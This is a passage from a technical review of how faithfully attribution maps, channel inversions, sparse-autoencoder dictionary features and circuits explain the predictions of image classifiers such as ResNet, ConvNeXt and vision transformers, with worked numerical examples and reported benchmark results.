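SmoothGrad was the only method that helped in both tasks, although its rankings were no better than random in the retraining test. Integrated gradients also did no better than random there, but in *FunnyBirds* it had the best average score among the methods that work with any network. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the studies used different networks and images and tested different things. A map can give people a useful hint without ranking the pixels well.

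Of these tests, only deletion and insertion can check a particular region in a particular photograph. The others assess a method over many images, or on a network built for the purpose. If a method does well on those tests, its next map is more credible but can still be wrong.

Vision transformers haven't made the comparison easier. *HiLRP* (2026) compared its method with 14 others on 10 networks. Some methods didn't run on every design, and the pointing accuracy of those that did varied by as much as 0.3 between networks. Pointing scores separated the methods poorly because most objects were large and near the centre. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting findings in the field to studies using different baselines, datasets and masking thresholds.

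*HiLRP* also examined Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used measure of whether removing random sets of pixels lowers the score more when the map gave those pixels more weight. On modern vision transformers, the average correlation was indistinguishable from zero for every method, and correlations varied far more between images than between methods. A slightly higher correlation is therefore no reason to prefer one method's regions over another's.

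## Do internal features isolate the evidence better than pixels?

Masks and attribution maps look for the evidence among pixels, where thousands of values interact before they affect a class score. One can also start near the end of the network, where the computation is simpler. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last grid and computes the raw score for class $c$ as a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant:

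$$S_c = \sum_i w_i^{(c)} h_i + \text{constant}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average of channel $i$ and $w_i^{(c)}$ is its weight for the class. If two channels have averages of 0.5 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and −1 for "elephant", they contribute 1.0 and −0.3 to the score. Because the score is a weighted sum, the "trunk or ear" problem doesn't arise at this layer. We still have to find where in the photograph each channel's value came from, which is much harder.

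### One image per channel

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, draws a separate image for each channel. The method runs the photograph through the network, takes the values of one channel, and passes them backwards to the pixels as backpropagation does. The network's weights stay frozen. Before any correction, the result is the gradient

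$$\nabla_x \; \tfrac12 \sum_{u,v} h_i(u,v)^2$$

where $h_i(u,v)$ is the channel's value at one position of the grid. It shows which changes to the pixels would strengthen the channel's present response.

These gradients are noisy, partly because the network shrinks its grids. Going backwards through a shrinking step puts zeros between the known positions, which can leave a regular pattern in the image. Shu therefore corrects the signal at the borders between the network's main stages. For each two-dimensional grid in the signal, the correction subtracts the mean, divides by the spread, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. With a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.1, a grid with the values 1 and 3 first becomes −1 and 1, then −0.4 and 0.6.

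Training adjusts only these scales and offsets to make the channel images, weighted by how strongly each channel responded, add up to the photograph. The method has no learned filters that could add detail and no penalty for unnatural images.

The sum of the channel images looks much more like the photograph than other reconstructions do. On a scale of structural similarity where 100 means identical, Shu reports 41.7 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, against 15.9 for a trained decoder and 7.5 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. (The ranking is less clear on the tiny CIFAR-100 photographs. With ResNet-18, the decoder won when Shu compared the images at 224 pixels and lost when he compared the same images at 32.)

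But the decoder and the search receive only the features, while Shu's method also uses gradients taken at the photograph. For example, max-pooling over two pixels gives the images $[1,0]$ and $[0,1]$ the same feature, but the gradient of the maximum is $[1,0]$ for the first and $[0,1]$ for the second, because only the larger pixel affects the maximum. Multiplying the gradient by the feature returns the original image, including the position of the larger pixel, which the feature doesn't contain. A sharp image from Shu's method, like one from DeconvNet, is therefore poor evidence of what a layer preserves.

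### Scenes that cancel

Shu found that the image of a single deep channel usually shows the whole scene, including the animal and its surroundings. These images differ in texture, colour and how strongly they emphasise each region. For ConvNeXt on bird photographs, one shared pattern accounted for an average of 77% of the energy (the squared pixel values) in all the channel images of a photograph. For ResNet-50 on pet photographs, the average was 96%. The same analysis of scrambled or random images gave at most 20%.

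To explain a class, Shu multiplies each channel image by the channel's weight for that class and adds up the results. Adding up only the positively weighted channels gives another picture of the whole scene, as does adding up only the negatively weighted ones. For ConvNeXt on the birds, each of these partial sums had 42.5% of its energy inside the bird's outline, compared with 72.2% for the full sum.

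Two pixels are enough to reproduce the effect. Let the first pixel show the bird and the second the background.

| | Bird | Background | Share of energy on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel with weight +1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 55% |
| Channel with weight −1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Weighted sum | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |

Neither channel singles out the bird on its own, but the background has the same value in both and cancels, leaving the small difference on the bird. Shu calls this destructive interference, by analogy with waves that cancel. If the classifier works this way, the evidence lies in the differences between channels, and it is a mistake to look for a single channel that holds it.

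The measurements support a weaker claim. All the channel images pass through the same gradients to reach the pixels, which could be enough to make them show the same scene. Training may add to this, because each step has to reproduce the photograph from only eight randomly drawn channels, which favors channels that each show the whole photograph. When Shu added a mild penalty on spread-out images, the channel images became more concentrated and the reconstructions of birds improved. Shu accepts that the spread depends partly on the training objective. The preprint reports no test on a classifier with random weights, which is the test that revealed the problem with guided backpropagation.

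The weighted sum also leaves out most of the difference in size between channel values, which affects the class score. A channel contributes its weight times its value to the score, but the corrections give nearly every channel image the same overall strength. If two channels each have a weight of 1 but average values of 10 and 0.1, the first contributes a hundred times as much to the score, yet both count about equally in the picture.

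The effect was absent from the one pure transformer that Shu tested, ViT-B/16. On the photographs of pets, the full sum did not have a larger share of its energy on the animal than both partial sums did. The method also worked much worse on this model, and its reconstructions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the photographs. Transformers may combine features differently, or the reconstructions may have been too poor to show the cancellation.

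### Removing channels and pixels

Shu tested whether the channel images indicate what the classifier uses. He outlined the tail in one photograph of a Birman, a breed of cat, and ranked the channels by how much of each channel image's energy fell on the tail. He then removed channels in that order from every test photograph of a Birman. For comparison, he also removed them in reverse order and at random.

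| Channels removed | Most energy on the tail first | Least energy on the tail first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The numbers are the average probability of "Birman". The ranking clearly gives some information about which channels matter, and it carried over from one photograph to others of the same breed, but it doesn't show that the tail matters. Channels that emphasise the tail may emphasise the rest of the cat too, and Shu didn't repeat the test with the face or the background, or cover the tail in the photographs. The test also covers only one class.

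A second test turned the class images into attribution maps by taking the strength of each pixel. With ConvNeXt, these maps beat Grad-CAM and two of its relatives at both deletion and insertion. On the birds, the deletion area was 0.164, against 0.409 for the best of the others (lower is better), and the insertion area was 0.762 against 0.628 (higher is better). On the pets, deletion was 0.384 against 0.571, and insertion was 0.817 against 0.746. The gains are large, but Grad-CAM and its relatives enlarge their maps from a coarse grid, while Shu's maps can pick out single edges. Deleting scattered edge pixels may disrupt a classifier's output more than deleting one smooth patch, even when both remove the same amount of evidence.

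Shu's maps overlapped less with the outlines of the animals than those of Score-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that Du and Hu also helped to develop. The average overlap on the birds was 0.32 for Shu's maps and 0.58 for Score-CAM, and on the pets it was 0.43 and 0.47. This is only weak evidence against the faithfulness of Shu's maps. The highest point of each map fell on the bird in 89% of cases, compared with 71% for the best of the other methods.

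The evidence is also spread over many channels. Shu kept a tenth of ConvNeXt's last channels and trained a new final layer on them for CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%, and a random tenth did as well as one chosen for variety. Many different sets of channels evidently carry enough information to classify the images, so a list of important channels may not be the only sufficient one.

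### A dictionary of features

A single channel's contribution is also hard to interpret because the channel often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained on the features of a layer in an existing network, that is meant to replace them with a longer list of more specific ones. Its encoder turns the layer's features into thousands of new values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original features from the nonzero ones. Each new value, here called a dictionary feature, has a fixed direction in the decoder, and these directions together form the dictionary.

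A common version keeps only the $k$ largest values:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - a)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + a$$

Here $x$ holds the layer's features, $z$ the dictionary features and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt features, while $a$ is a learned offset. Suppose a layer has two features with the values $[3,5]$, the offset is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions $[1,0]$, $[0,1]$ and $[0.6,0.8]$. If the encoder uses the same directions, it computes 3, 5 and 5.8. With $k=1$ it keeps only 5.8, and the decoder returns $5.8 \times [0.6, 0.8] = [3.48, 4.64]$. This describes the layer with only one dictionary feature, but leaves a reconstruction error of $x-\hat{x}=[-0.48, 0.36]$, whose squared length is about 1% of that of $x$.

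*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained such dictionaries on the layers of three vision transformers: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The researchers then mixed dictionary features with the network's raw ones and rated 640 per layer without knowing which were which. They looked at the images and patches that activated each feature most and rated whether it was interpretable as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Sixteen students without special knowledge of the field did the same. Both groups found the dictionary features clearly more interpretable in every layer, though less so in the middle of the network, where some features respond to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

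The researchers also sorted 6,600 dictionary features into categories, 200 for each layer of each network. Features that respond to colours and lines dominate the early layers, and those that respond to objects and their parts become more common in the later ones. Some features respond to curves at a particular angle, and others to a fixed position in the image, regardless of what the image shows.

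### From dictionary features to a prediction

The residual replacement model links the dictionary features of neighbouring layers into a graph. The name refers to the residual stream, the running list of features at each position to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. To explain a prediction, a program looks for a circuit, a small part of the graph that accounts for the class score. It rates the link from a feature $u$ to a feature $d$ in the next layer by

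$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the raw class score minus the average raw score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over many images. If $u$ is 2 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 3 to the score, the link rates $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$.

The program first selects the $k$ features in the last layer that matter most to the class. It then works backward one layer at a time, selecting the $k$ features in each layer with the strongest links to those already chosen. Choosing features by their links to the circuit rather than by their total effect made the circuits more faithful. Correcting for the noisy gradients of vision transformers also improved faithfulness.

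One example uses three features per layer to explain why a network recognised a Granny Smith apple. The features in the early layers are mainly for green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. Layer 9 has a feature that combines colour and shape and responds only to Granny Smiths. An attribution map could not show this progression, because it would only highlight the apple.

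To measure faithfulness, the researchers set every feature outside the circuit to its median and checked how much of the class score remained. If the score is 10 with all features intact, 2 with all of them set to their medians and 9 with only the circuit intact, the circuit is $(9-2)/(10-2) = 87.5\%$ faithful. They averaged faithfulness over circuits of many sizes and over 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

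| Circuit built from | Ordinary classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary features | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Selected raw features | 61% | 43% | 32% |
| Selected dictionary features | 94% | 85% | 82% |

The selected dictionary features do far better than either alternative. However, the averages include circuits that contain nearly all the features, so they don't show how much of the score the three-feature apple circuit would preserve. The test for necessity is less informative, because removing a random circuit from the ordinary classifier lowered the score by 78%, compared with 99.6% for the selected circuit.

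The researchers also tested the links inside the circuit by switching off its features in one layer and measuring its features in later layers. In the ordinary classifier, these later features fell by 55% on average, compared with 36% in random circuits. Much of what drives them evidently lies outside the circuit.

The most practical result concerns misleading cues. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph included a graffiti feature. The researchers switched off that feature and one feature in each of six other classes with known misleading cues. They then tested whether the network could tell photographs of the real object from photographs that showed only the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point. A method that analyses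 the whole training set of each class reached 0.917.

This is stronger evidence than a map, because changing the supposed cause changed the network's behaviour across many images. It also identifies the graffiti, and not just the side of the car, as the evidence. But the researchers already knew which cues to expect and picked the features by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would find a cue nobody suspected.

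Circuits can also be built from connections. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looks for the connections a vision transformer needs for each ImageNet class. In ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy. However, each circuit describes a class in general, so explaining the prediction for one photograph still requires finding which of the circuit's connections mattered for that photograph.

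### What does a dictionary feature mean?

A dictionary feature's contribution to a prediction explains little unless we know what the feature responds to. People usually look at the images that activate it most, but it is hard to separate properties that occur together this way. If all the top images show an elephant's wrinkled grey skin, the feature could be responding to the wrinkles or the colour.

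Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use feature inversion to tell such cases apart. They strengthen or weaken one dictionary feature, pass the altered features through a decoder and compare the resulting images. If the wrinkles deepen and the colour stays the same, the feature probably stands for wrinkles. They don't decode the dictionary's own reconstruction, which would bring in its errors. Instead they keep the original features $x$ and add only the change:

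$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the value of the dictionary feature, $w_k$ is its direction, and $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies its value. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma = 1$ leaves it unchanged.

They tested the explanations by giving them to a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and having it predict which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the language model's accuracy for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

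| What the language model saw | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A description in words | 59.0% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus altered reconstructions | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activation | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus altered reconstructions | 71.4% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions add about one point for the birds and lower the score for ImageNet. Ordinary photographs in which the feature is inactive help more. The decoder may be part of the problem, since its image prior can change details unrelated to the feature. Even with all the evidence, the model was wrong about more than a quarter of the bird pairs, so knowing roughly what a feature responds to is not enough to know what it means.

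A feature may also seem meaningful to people partly by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained dictionaries for CLIP with random ones of the same design. Some of the trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained and random features did not always differ sharply. In a language model, too, a dictionary whose directions stayed frozen during training came close to a fully trained one in a test of whether single features identify concepts (0.67 against 0.72), although it explained only half as much of the variance (0.43 against 0.85). The blind ratings of the three vision transformers compared dictionary features only with raw ones, and a random dictionary would have been a useful third group.

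Training the same dictionary twice can also give different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found this in language models, and more training did not prevent it. One older type of dictionary was almost perfectly stable but reconstructed the features much less accurately. Dictionaries trained on a language model with random weights had hardly any stable features, which suggests that the stable features in trained models reflect something those models learned. Because of this instability, two equally good dictionaries could list different features as the causes of the same prediction.

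### Where in the image did it come from?

A transformer moves information between patches, so the patch where a dictionary feature is most active may not be the part of the photograph that activated it. In an example from *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a feature that seems to stand for despair was most active at a patch of bare floor in the background, but tracing its value back through the network pointed to spilled pills. The residual replacement model averages each feature over all patches to keep the circuits small, so it doesn't locate features in the image.

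Tracing a feature back to the pixels is the same task as explaining a class score, with the feature in place of the score. It requires the same decisions about baselines and what counts as a contribution, and a feature that responds to "trunk or ear" is as hard to explain as a class that does. The dictionary can make the task easier if its features are simpler functions of the image than the class score is. A first-layer feature for green surely is simpler, but a layer 9 feature that responds only to Granny Smiths hardly seems simpler than the Granny Smith class score.

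*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a ConvNeXt classifier to recognise aircraft and trained a dictionary of features on its last stage. Blurring the regions of a photograph where selected features were active lowered the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did, especially when the blur included neighbouring patches. Suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the classifier's prediction.

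So the features helped locate useful regions of the image, but they did not cause the prediction on their own. Blurring a wing removes everything the network could detect there, while suppressing one feature leaves the others that respond to the same wing. For this classifier, at least, a region of pixels isolated the evidence better than a single internal feature.

### What the dictionary leaves out

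Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct can still affect the prediction. The residual replacement model keeps this remainder in the graph as an error node for each layer, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for models that handle images and text. The graph therefore includes the remainder's effect, but nobody can say what the error node represents. In the Granny Smith circuit, the error seems to contribute significantly to the next layer's features at two points. One is between layers 8 and 9, where the feature for the apple itself appears.

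Unexplained variance, the usual measure of a dictionary's error, can make the error look smaller than it is. In the residual replacement model, a dictionary is acceptable if it leaves less than 15% of the variance unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which a single direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the features. A dictionary left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but that is about a third of the 3.8% outside that direction, so the paper puts the unexplained share of the "content" at 34%. If the three transformers above have a similar direction, a dictionary could pass the 15% test while missing much of what distinguishes one photograph from another.

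Small errors can also add up when a dictionary replaces part of the computation. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained sparse features to predict the output of CLIP's MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. The prediction for a layer can use the sparse features of that layer and all earlier ones, so it splits into one contribution per layer. On average, the predictions explained 85% to 95% of the variance, with the largest errors in the later middle layers.

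When these predictions replace the real outputs, each layer receives the errors of earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues report that the replacement preserves CLIP's accuracy best in the later layers or when it is limited to the one token that summarises the image. Keeping only the four most important of the twelve layers' contributions to the final features recovered the original accuracy. This narrows the evidence to a few stages of the computation but doesn't show which parts of the photograph it came from. The replaced model can also reach the right class through somewhat different computations from the original.
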